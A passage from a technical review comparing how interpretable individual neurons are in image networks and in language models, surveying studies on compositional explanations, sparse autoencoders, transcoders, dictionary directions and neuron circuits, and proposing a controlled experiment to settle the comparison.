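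These choices affect how well an empty label can score. A label that is true of every input has an intersection over union equal to the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron. It would score 0.005 for an image unit, but at least 0.05 for a text neuron and 0.5 for one that is active half the time. The neuron that scored 0.586 probably has a nearly empty label. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and rules out a few words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", in the second. Most sentence pairs would fit, and Mu and Andreas call the neuron's meaning unclear.

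They also inspected 128 random image units by hand, using the formulas as a guide. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as bookcases and fire stations. Some meaningful units had labels that looked like nonsense. One labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. They report no matching count for text neurons, so the study gives no figure for the gap between image and text neurons.

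The image network also tended to be more accurate when units with higher explanation scores were active (a correlation of 0.31), while the text model tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that lists of words can describe only the text model's shortcuts. One neuron, for instance, responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the model towards "contradiction". A neuron that represented something closer to the meaning of the sentences would score badly because no formula in the search could express it.

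Even a test carefully designed to work for both vision and language models would have limits. *CoSy* (2024) notes that methods of this kind need images in which every region has a label, and that they apply mainly to convolutional neurons. Text has no obvious equivalent of an outlined region. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that a search that keeps ten formulas at each step can miss the best one, so some low scores may reflect a poor search.

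*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses the reliance on the highest activations by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and searching for a formula for each one. If a text neuron responded strongly to "nobody" and weakly to many other words, separate formulas could reveal the difference.

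### The same layers for images and text

Some models process images and text in the same MLP layers. LLaVA 1.5 combines a language model with CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of vectors. These vectors pass through the language model along with the text tokens, so each MLP neuron has an activation for every part of the picture and every token. If the data explanation in the table at the start of this section is right, neurons that respond to images should be easier to interpret than neurons that respond to text.

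Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, ran about 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions through LLaVA. For each of its 352,256 neurons, they took the 50 examples that activated it most and checked whether the neuron had responded to the picture, the text or both. In more than 80% of their examples, 5.4% of neurons responded only to the picture, 14.2% only to the text and 5.5% to both. One neuron that responds to both is activated by doughnuts in the picture and by words about doughnuts in the description.

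The researchers then selected 800 clear cases of each type. GPT-4o wrote each label from five examples, and a simulator used the label to predict the activations on five others. They scored the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, as Bills and colleagues had for GPT-2. They repeated the procedure on a second model, InternVL 2.5, and also tried giving GPT-4o random examples instead of strongly activating ones.

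| Model | Examples used to write the label | Image neurons | Text neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | Strongest | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Random | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.175 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Strongest | 0.148 | 0.194 | 0.185 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Random | 0.132 | 0.104 | 0.154 |

With labels written from the strongest examples, image neurons scored lowest in both models. This is the opposite of what the data explanation predicts, but text and images used different simulators. For text, GPT-4o predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token. It couldn't locate objects precisely enough to do this for pictures, so the researchers used an image segmentation program, Grounded SAM 2, to outline whatever matched the label, and predicted 1 inside the outline and 0 outside.

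An all-or-nothing prediction lowers the score of even a perfect label. Suppose a picture has ten positions, three of them on a lamp, and a lamp neuron has activations of 10, 4 and 1 on those three positions and 0 elsewhere. If the program outlines the lamp exactly, the correlation is 0.75. A simulator that can predict a different value for each position could reach 1.

The results with random examples also suggest that the image simulator was a bottleneck. Switching from random to strong examples raised the score for text neurons by about 0.09 in both models, but raised the score for image neurons by only 0.02. Strong examples should have produced better labels for image neurons too, so perhaps the simulator couldn't use the better labels. With random examples, image neurons scored higher than text neurons in InternVL.

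The text neurons may have looked more interpretable than they are because the text consisted entirely of descriptions of everyday photographs. Such text would not reveal that a neuron also responds to legal citations or Korean. BERT's neurons likewise seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text.

LLaVA's language model was trained on text before it received any images, and CLIP converts those images to vectors before they reach it. Its image neurons therefore don't show what an MLP would learn from images alone. Xu and colleagues found polysemantic neurons of all three types, including an image neuron that responds to both people and brackets, but they didn't count them.

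### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train a transformer and a convolutional network on images, and another of each on text. All four should have the same activation function and the same number of layers and neurons per layer. They should also be trained on the same kind of task, unlike InceptionV1 and GPT-2. One way is to convert the images into sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, then train every network to predict the next token.

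Researchers would sample neurons from every layer and record each one's activation at single positions, just after the nonlinearity. To adapt the choice task, they could divide each neuron's activation range into five bands, from barely active to most active. Participants would study examples from all five bands, then judge which of two new positions activates the neuron more. Weighting each band by its share of the neuron's total activation would keep the strongest responses from dominating the score.

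People can predict the responses of a neuron that has several recognisable meanings, so participants should also sort its examples by theme. The number of unrelated themes would measure polysemanticity more directly than prediction accuracy does.

Pictures are easier to judge than text, so the experiment needs two controls in every network. One is a set of random directions, as in Network Dissection's rotation test. The other is a set of artificial units with known meanings, such as a unit that activates exactly where a dog or the word "dog" appears. A neuron's score could then be

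adjusted score = (neuron − random direction) / (known unit − random direction).

Suppose people are right 80% of the time for image neurons, 65% for random directions and 95% for known units. For text, suppose the figures are 70%, 60% and 80%. The raw neuron scores differ by ten points, but both adjusted scores are 0.5 because each neuron score is halfway between the scores for random directions and known units. The raw gap would then come entirely from pictures being easier to judge.

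The cost needn't be prohibitive. With 84 neurons per network and 30 responses for each neuron in each band, four networks would need 50,400 responses. The two controls would triple that to about 151,000. Zimmermann and colleagues collected about 133,000 responses for around $12,000, although reading text would take longer than looking at photographs. An automated version would be cheaper, but it would first need a measure of similarity between passages that agrees with human judgement. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues named language models as a direction for future work.

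If image neurons had higher adjusted scores than text neurons in both architectures, the difference would have to come from the data. If convolution raised the scores for both images and text, that would support the convolution explanation. If all four networks scored about the same, the remaining possible causes would be the original tests and the design choices that this experiment holds fixed, such as the activation function.

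A difference between image and text networks alone wouldn't show that rare features cause it. To test this, researchers could train more text networks on the same amount of text but with fewer rare words and phrases. If rarity is the cause, neurons in those networks should have fewer unrelated meanings.

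## Image neurons examined beyond their strongest responses

People did well on the strongest responses of image units but much worse on weaker ones, so a neuron can appear to respond to only one kind of thing in a catalogue and still respond weakly to others. Researchers have found neurons with such mixed responses in several image networks, including in the layer that contains the curve detectors.

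### Random directions and dispensable units

Researchers doubted that single neurons were special before most of the cataloguing was done. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the images x that maximise φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is a layer's list of activations and v is a direction. When v picked out a single unit, the best images shared a theme, such as a diagonal stroke in handwritten digits. The best images for a random v seemed to share a theme just as often, both in a digit classifier and in AlexNet. They concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole rather than to its units. They judged the images by eye, gave no counts, and acknowledged that the method doesn't explain how a layer behaves on other images.

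This result and Network Dissection's rotation test, in which the number of detected concepts fell by 80%, can both hold even though they seem to conflict, because the rotation test covers more of the activation range than a method that looks only at the strongest responses. Suppose one channel responds only to heads and another only to lamps. Each object covers 0.5% of positions, the two never coincide, and each channel's activation on its object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A direction made of 0.8 times the head channel plus 0.6 times the lamp channel can reach 8 on heads but only 6 on lamps, so its strongest responses all come from heads. However, only 57% of its top 0.5% of positions show heads, and its overlap score for heads is 0.40, compared with 1 for the original channel. A random rotation of 256 channels mixes far more than two, so the overlap usually falls further.

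Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction in AlexNet whose top images consistently showed heads, but the direction matched heads less well over the whole dataset. *Feature Visualization* reports, from experience with InceptionV1, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised a different doubt. They asked whether networks depend on their selective units, and measured selectivity as

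selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_other is its average on all other classes. They then fixed one unit at a time at zero and recorded the damage to the network's performance. The correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In an 11-layer convolutional network it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a ResNet-50, selective units mattered no more than others.

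This is only weak evidence about whether neurons are clean. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A perfect curve detector would score close to 0, because photographs of almost every class contain curves.

A unit can also matter for a few classes while barely affecting overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended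 to cause a larger drop in its worst-affected class. Choosing the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the unit's importance, but the worst-affected classes usually matched what the unit appeared to detect.

Removing one unit may also have little effect because others carry the same information, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that when researchers removed several units at once, the results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Removing the French neuron from the largest Pythia model likewise had little effect, so a neuron's importance is a poor guide to how many meanings it has in either kind of network.

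AlexNet's fully connected layers, which have no spatial grid, provided better early evidence of mixed neurons. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that hidden neurons in these layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. An image optimised to activate one of them combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. The best-known catalogues of image neurons cover only convolutional channels, so they omit these neurons.

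### Curve orientations without a neuron

Liv Gorton studied InceptionV1's curve detectors again in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Most of the curve detectors in layer 3b are among the 96 channels of its five-by-five branch. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on that branch with 768 features, eight per channel. To check what a feature responds to, she sampled photographs from ten equal bands of its activation range instead of only the strongest activations. She also tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that earlier researchers had used to test the neurons.

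Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, which supports the original account of those neurons. Others responded to orientations at which no single neuron had a clear peak. Gorton plots a selection of these new detectors but gives no total, so the share of the layer's curve features that lack their own neuron is unknown.

The new features don't prove that the layer is in superposition. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary learning, the general name for methods like sparse autoencoders, can find interpretable features even without superposition. Because orientation varies smoothly, a dictionary this large might also divide it more finely than the network does. Still, the result shows that the layer can distinguish curves that a list of its neurons would leave out.

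A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations gives more direct evidence of mixing. The autoencoder split most of the neuron's activity among three features, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with stronger pressure towards sparsity. The double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. This fits her suspicion, but it also means the sparsity setting partly determines how separate the curves appear.

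She found similar mixtures elsewhere in the early layers:

- A neuron in the second layer that the original catalogue couldn't classify split into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and more complex line patterns.
- A neuron in layer 3b that prefers boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries.

An autoencoder trained on all of layer 3b showed that many features spread across several branches, though Gorton had expected each to stay within one. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so they are cleaner than much of their layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* also reports examples of superposition across layers. Gorton thinks her examples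 are representative but doesn't try to show this systematically, so they can't be used to estimate how common mixed neurons are.

### Neurons against dictionary directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find learned dictionary directions easier to recognise than neurons. They used Zimmermann and colleagues' choice task, with nine strong and nine weak example images for each unit. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed responses from 133, 130 and 129 of them. Each person saw only neurons or only dictionary directions.

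The researchers tested 80 neurons from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. To find a matching direction for each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the whole layer's activations on those images:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with no negative entries in Z or D.

Each row of A holds the activations for one input, each column of D is a direction, and Z contains the strength of each direction in each input. The researchers learned ten directions per neuron and kept the one that was most often strongest across the 300 images.

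Their first experiment exposed a shortcut in the task. If a unit's strong images all show fish and its weak images all show dogs, a participant can answer by matching animals without noticing that the unit detects scales. In the other two experiments, the researchers drew the weak images from the same categories as the strong ones or from related categories.

| Network | Categories matched | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
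|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage of dictionary directions was statistically significant each time. If people guess when they don't know, the second row means that they knew the answer in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary directions. The difference is substantial, though most of the neurons' strongest responses still made some sense to people. The directions were also at least as important as the neurons to the networks' decisions, measured by how sensitive the output is to each.

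In both networks, dictionary directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. This doesn't fit well with the claim that image neurons become more polysemantic with depth. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which later layers contain clearer features but individual neurons don't become clearer.

The comparison slightly favours the dictionary, because the researchers picked one direction out of ten but chose neurons without regard to how well they behaved. It also uses only strong responses, with the nine example images coming from the top 150. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and concluded that they had only partly removed the category shortcut.

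### When neurons mislead about networks

Judged by their neurons, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally interpretable. Judged by dictionary directions, ResNet-50 was significantly better. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which they estimate from how widely each direction d spreads over a layer's p neurons:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. A direction that lies along one neuron scores 1, and one that spreads evenly over every neuron scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 channels, a direction spread evenly over about 100 channels would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45.

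They warn that comparing neurons mixes up whether a network has recognisable features with whether those features line up with its neurons. Two networks could have equally clear features even if one's neurons are much harder to interpret. The automated study of 835 image networks may have the same problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes that the differences between networks in that study came mainly from a tail of very uninterpretable units, which it links to superposition.

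The warning is sound, but the alignment scores are weaker evidence for it. They differ by only 0.05, and ten directions learned from 300 images may be broad blends rather than the network's own features. The comparison also covers only two convolutional networks, so it can't show how much alignment varies between image networks and transformers. If the argument carries over to language, GPT-2's low neuron scores don't mean its features are hard to interpret. There would still be a difference between GPT-2's neurons and InceptionV1's to explain, because the two models might differ in how closely their features align with neurons.

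### Taking a mixed channel apart

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer et al., 2025) works with channels directly instead of replacing them with learned directions. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, it looks for channels that help recognize two or more classes. Such a channel might detect something the classes share, such as fur on two breeds of dog, or it might detect two unrelated things.

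To tell these cases apart, they measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the channel's response to each of the two classes. They counted the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions was below 0.5. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47.

They then divided the channel's inputs into those that matter mainly for clocks (C), those that matter mainly for cauliflowers (F) and the rest (R). One new channel receives C + R and another receives F + R. A third receives only R, which the network subtracts so that it doesn't count twice:

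(C + R) + (F + R) − R = C + F + R.

The sum is the original input, so the network's output stays the same. Across all channels that met the definition, the first new channel's average response to its own class was 114% of the original channel's, and its response to the other class was −9%. For the second, the figures were 125% and −21%.

The clean split suggests that the previous layer still represents the two things differently and that this channel mixes them, much as InceptionV1 merges its car detector into units for dogs. But Hesse and colleagues don't report what share of channels is polysemantic. Their definition also relies on class labels, so it would miss a channel that mixes two textures found in many classes.

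### A score over the whole activation range

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that uses every image instead of a fixed number of top examples. For each pair of images n and m, a separate image model supplies a similarity s. The score for a unit is the weighted average

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ,

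where a is the unit's activation, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A unit scores high if the images that activate it resemble one another.

In the vision transformer of a large CLIP model, the best original unit in each tested layer scored 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features scored higher than the original units.

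These numbers provide almost no evidence about the image neurons in the catalogues. In most of the layers tested, the "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. These coordinates can also be negative, and the rescaling lowers their scores as a result. Suppose a coordinate reaches its maximum on parrots, which appear in 1% of images, and is halfway up its range on all other images. Rescaling gives parrots an activation of 1 and other images 0.5. Pairs of parrots then supply only about 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of random images. If the other images had activations of 0, as they could after ReLU, the same preference for parrots would give a high score.

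Pach and colleagues checked the score against people's judgements. For 1,000 pairs of units, people compared the 16 images that activated each unit most and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. But people saw only the top images, so the study doesn't validate the part of the score that depends on weaker activations. Applying the score to InceptionV1 after ReLU would be more useful here than another comparison with residual-stream coordinates.

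### How far the gap shrinks

None of this lowers the 76% of units that raters found interpretable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, because that figure describes only the strongest responses. The roughly twofold lead over ordinary transformers on similar tests therefore remains. When Colin and colleagues controlled for categories, people's accuracy with ResNet-50's neurons fell by only 2.6 points.

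The share of image neurons with a single meaning is probably well below 76%. Looking only at the top 0.5% of positions, Mu and Andreas judged 31% of their ResNet-18 units to be at least partly mixed. Weaker responses could reveal many more mixed units, but no one has counted them across a whole image network. The 35% figure for ordinary transformers also leaves out weaker responses, so a count over the full range would lower both figures and could narrow or widen the gap between them.

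## Language model neurons re-examined in circuits

People who looked only at strong activations could make sense of about a third of the neurons in ordinary transformers. Bricken and colleagues also sampled weak activations, in a very small model, and found that the typical neuron made no sense. Researchers have since found that, in much larger models, neurons do nearly as well as learned features on some tests and far worse on others.

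### Neurons in a one-layer model

One of the researchers scored the model's neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which was which. A unit earned points if he could confidently say what it responded to, if the explanation was specific, and if it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the next tokens the unit made more likely. The samples came from 11 equal intervals between zero and the unit's highest activation. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units.

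The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider anything that scores above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 means the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. A sizeable minority of neurons can still be clear when the median is 0, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier figure of about a third.

Automated tests gave the same result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a label for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations. Half of the test text came from across the unit's activation range. The predictions were much better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the labels to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

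One learned feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Someone reading through the neurons would have missed this feature, because their 20 strongest examples included Arabic only once across all 512 neurons. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

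This is strong evidence that neurons in this model are mixed, but the model is an extreme case, since GPT-2 XL has 600 times as many neurons.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the comparison in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried setting all but the ten largest neuron activations at each token to zero. A language model then labelled each unit and predicted whether that unit would be active on new text.

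| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of an untrained network | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.817 |

With the threshold, neurons score almost as high as the features. These scores are less impressive given the first row, where a network with random weights scores nearly as high as Gemma's ordinary neurons. Measured from that baseline, all of Gemma's neurons together have only 30% of the features' advantage. The untrained network had no threshold, so some of the gain in the third row could come from the threshold rather than from anything Gemma learned.

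The threshold also discards most of the variance in the layer's output. Ten neurons per token account for 16% of that variance in Gemma and 24% in Llama.

One of the researchers then read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 units of each kind from Gemma, without knowing which kind of unit the texts came from. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 32 of the thresholded neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features. By this test, neurons were about as interpretable as autoencoder features, but mainly because the autoencoder features did badly too. Most of the transcoder features' advantage came from units that respond to surface details such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

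### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as m, the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs.

To test a set of neurons C, the researchers let those neurons behave normally and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. Then

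faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(M) comes from the full model and m(∅) from a model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's neurons and lets all the others run. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it should help with the task.

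Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP layer's output, which earlier circuit studies had used. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than those based on MLP outputs, at similar levels of faithfulness. The method also worked in Gemma 2 2B.

They also changed the way they ranked neurons. Their method, called RelP, estimates a neuron's importance as

[v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v,

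where v(x) is its activation on the original sentence and v(x′) its activation on a version with the subject's number changed. The derivative ∂m/∂v says how much the measure would change with a small change in the neuron. Derivatives can mislead in a deep network, because a small change may have a very different effect from a large one. RelP reduces the problem by freezing the attention weights, the normalisation and the curved part of the activation function at their values for that sentence. The researchers used this simplified model only to rank neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original.

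With this ranking, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of autoencoder features had to be about the same size.

Some individual neurons had large and sensible effects. In a second experiment, Llama answered questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions by rescaling one neuron's activation. An automatic label links that neuron to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

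### Mixed neurons in a small circuit

A circuit can be small even if every neuron in it has several meanings. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns, chess moves and Korean text. The sentences in the agreement test contain plural nouns but no chess moves or Korean text, so in that test the neuron appears to detect only plural nouns.

Fixing the remaining neurons at their averages also narrows the task. The averages already contain whatever stays the same across the test sentences, such as that they are in English and that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to account for the difference between singular and plural.

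Arora and colleagues list a mixed group of neurons. One in layer 17 activates on plural nouns in several languages, as one would hope. Another, in layer 31, is labeled as responding to "there" and "here" when its activation is positive, and to the letter "G" in connection with train stations when it is negative. A neuron in layer 25 has a label about Chinese names for one sign of its activation and common English words for the other. These labels are automatic and some may be wrong, but the list doesn't look like a set of 200 grammar neurons. In the Dallas example, the researchers chose 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels from a circuit of 257.

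Subject-verb agreement is also a favourable task if rare features are the ones that share neurons. Processing English constantly requires the model to distinguish singular from plural subjects, and a feature this common and useful should get its own neurons.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are neurons, even though a transcoder can learn any directions that help it imitate an MLP layer.

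To compare the two, they needed one input direction for each neuron, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights. When its gate is strongly positive, Swish hardly changes the gate's value, and the activation is roughly a product:

a ≈ (w_gate · x) × (w_in · x).

If the two factors are about equal in size, the input change that raises the product fastest points along w_in + w_gate. If the second factor is negative, the activation is negative and this direction becomes w_in − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones.

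They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. This criterion is demanding because in Gemma 3 4B, where the directions have 2,560 entries, the best match between a random direction and any neuron in the layer would be about 0.1.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but active far more often than the rest. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the features and 64% of all feature activity at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. At that depth, with the cutoff at 0.6, their share of activity ranged from 38% to 83% across transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With the stricter cutoff, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranged from 14% to 59%. The share was usually lower in the first half.

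Ye and colleagues had found far fewer matches, with only 5.7% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B's middle layer having nearly the same output direction as a transcoder feature. But they set the cutoff for a match at 0.9, and their transcoder had fewer than two features per neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the share of neurons with a match above 0.9 rose from 56% to 86% as they widened the transcoder from about 32,000 to 256,000 features.

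Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from different random weights, which suggests that they reflect something in the language model. The size of this difference depends on the type of transcoder. In one type, about half or more of the recurring features were neuron features at every size tested. In another, 67,000 features recurred but only about 13,000 features in the dictionary were neuron features, so neurons can't be the only stable structure that transcoders find.

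None of this requires the neurons to have a single meaning. In Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, so it leaves out much of what the neuron does. A neuron feature can also have the same mixture of meanings as its neuron. For example, one neuron in layer 22 responds both to "red" and to words such as "transparent" and "visibility", and so does a neuron feature in one transcoder. A different transcoder had two features for "red" alone, whose output directions were roughly combinations of this neuron's output direction with those of a neuron for colour words and a couple of other neurons.

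### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested more directly whether units have a recognizable meaning. They showed Claude ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which of the two units a new excerpt activated. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but clearly worse when the excerpts were spread across the range.

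This explains much of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues kept only the strongest activations and found neurons nearly as interpretable as features, while Bricken and colleagues covered the whole range of activations and found neurons much less interpretable. People's accuracy on units in the image network ResNet-50 also fell when the photographs came from less extreme activations. The combination of clean strong responses and mixed weaker ones is therefore not unique to language models.

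Like the choice task with photographs, the test can flatter a neuron with two strong meanings, such as "red" and "transparent".

### A test on 1,500 phrases

Neurons did worst on specific two-word phrases such as "public health". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 phrases whose words occur together much more often than they would by chance. Each phrase appeared at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text. For each one, they collected 1,600 passages that contained it and 1,600 near misses with only one of its words in the relevant place.

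They then searched the first six layers for the single unit that best separated the two groups and checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase.

| Model | Units | Strongest example contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 21.7% |
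| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neurons in selected experts | 20.1% |

The neurons did carry information about the phrases. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron in a layer ranked a passage with the phrase above a near miss about 85% to 89% of the time. Eight neurons together did so 98% to 99% of the time. So a typical phrase activates several neurons, each of which responds more strongly to something else, and their combination identifies the phrase. This is expected if rare features share neurons, and it matches what Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" in the Pythia models.

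Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 128 small MLPs, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Together, the experts have 90,112 neurons per layer, about nine times the 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. If phrases share neurons because neurons are scarce, more phrases should have their own neuron in Gemma 4, and they did. But this difference could also come from the models' training or total size, or from each expert handling a narrower range of text.

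A neuron can fail this test despite having one broad meaning, so the 0.0% doesn't mean that every neuron involved was polysemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to medical topics in general would fail if it helped detect "public health" but its strongest example was about surgery.

The transcoder's score also depends on how researchers train it. For Qwen 3 4B, a standard transcoder separated the phrases as well as the one in the table, but its best features matched the phrase only 2.6% of the time. The table's higher figure came from a training method that restricts the transcoder to part of its dictionary at each step. A large gap between neurons and features therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

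The test also didn't vary how common the features were. It would be stronger evidence about rarity if the researchers had sorted the phrases by frequency and found that the common ones were more likely to have their own neurons. The results by depth do fit the idea, since the phrases come from early layers and the cleaner neurons appear later. Transcoders also tend to copy fewer neurons in early layers.

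### New methods and new models

Bills and colleagues already used activations, so the switch from MLP outputs to activations can't explain why GPT-2's neurons scored so badly. Arora and colleagues corrected a mistake in how researchers had built circuits, and their result provides little evidence about whether a better label for a GPT-2 neuron exists.

The models have changed as well. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and the largest Gemma model in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study has 18 times as many. All of these newer models use gated activations, which could make strong responses more selective. A gated neuron multiplies values from two sets of weights, while a GELU neuron has only one set. Suppose a neuron's intended input gives 10 on each set and an unrelated input gives 3. The GELU neuron would respond to the unrelated input 30% as strongly as to the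 intended one, and the gated neuron only about 9% as strongly. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models store more features without losing sparsity, but they didn't test this by training gated and ungated models.

Gating can also make a neuron harder to interpret. The "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined was interpretable only when both of its inputs were negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so such activations tend to be small, and a method that keeps only the strongest neurons at each token would often discard them.

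The effect of model size is just as hard to isolate. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, the share of transcoder activity that came from neuron features rose from 58% in the 1B model to 83% in the 27B model. But the larger models have more neurons per layer, while the transcoders all had the same number of features, so a larger share of those features could copy neurons even if the neurons were no more interpretable. Applying the sorting and phrase tests to GPT-2 XL would show how much of the improvement comes from the methods. Training two models on the same text, one with GELU and one with a gated activation, would show how much comes from the neurons themselves.
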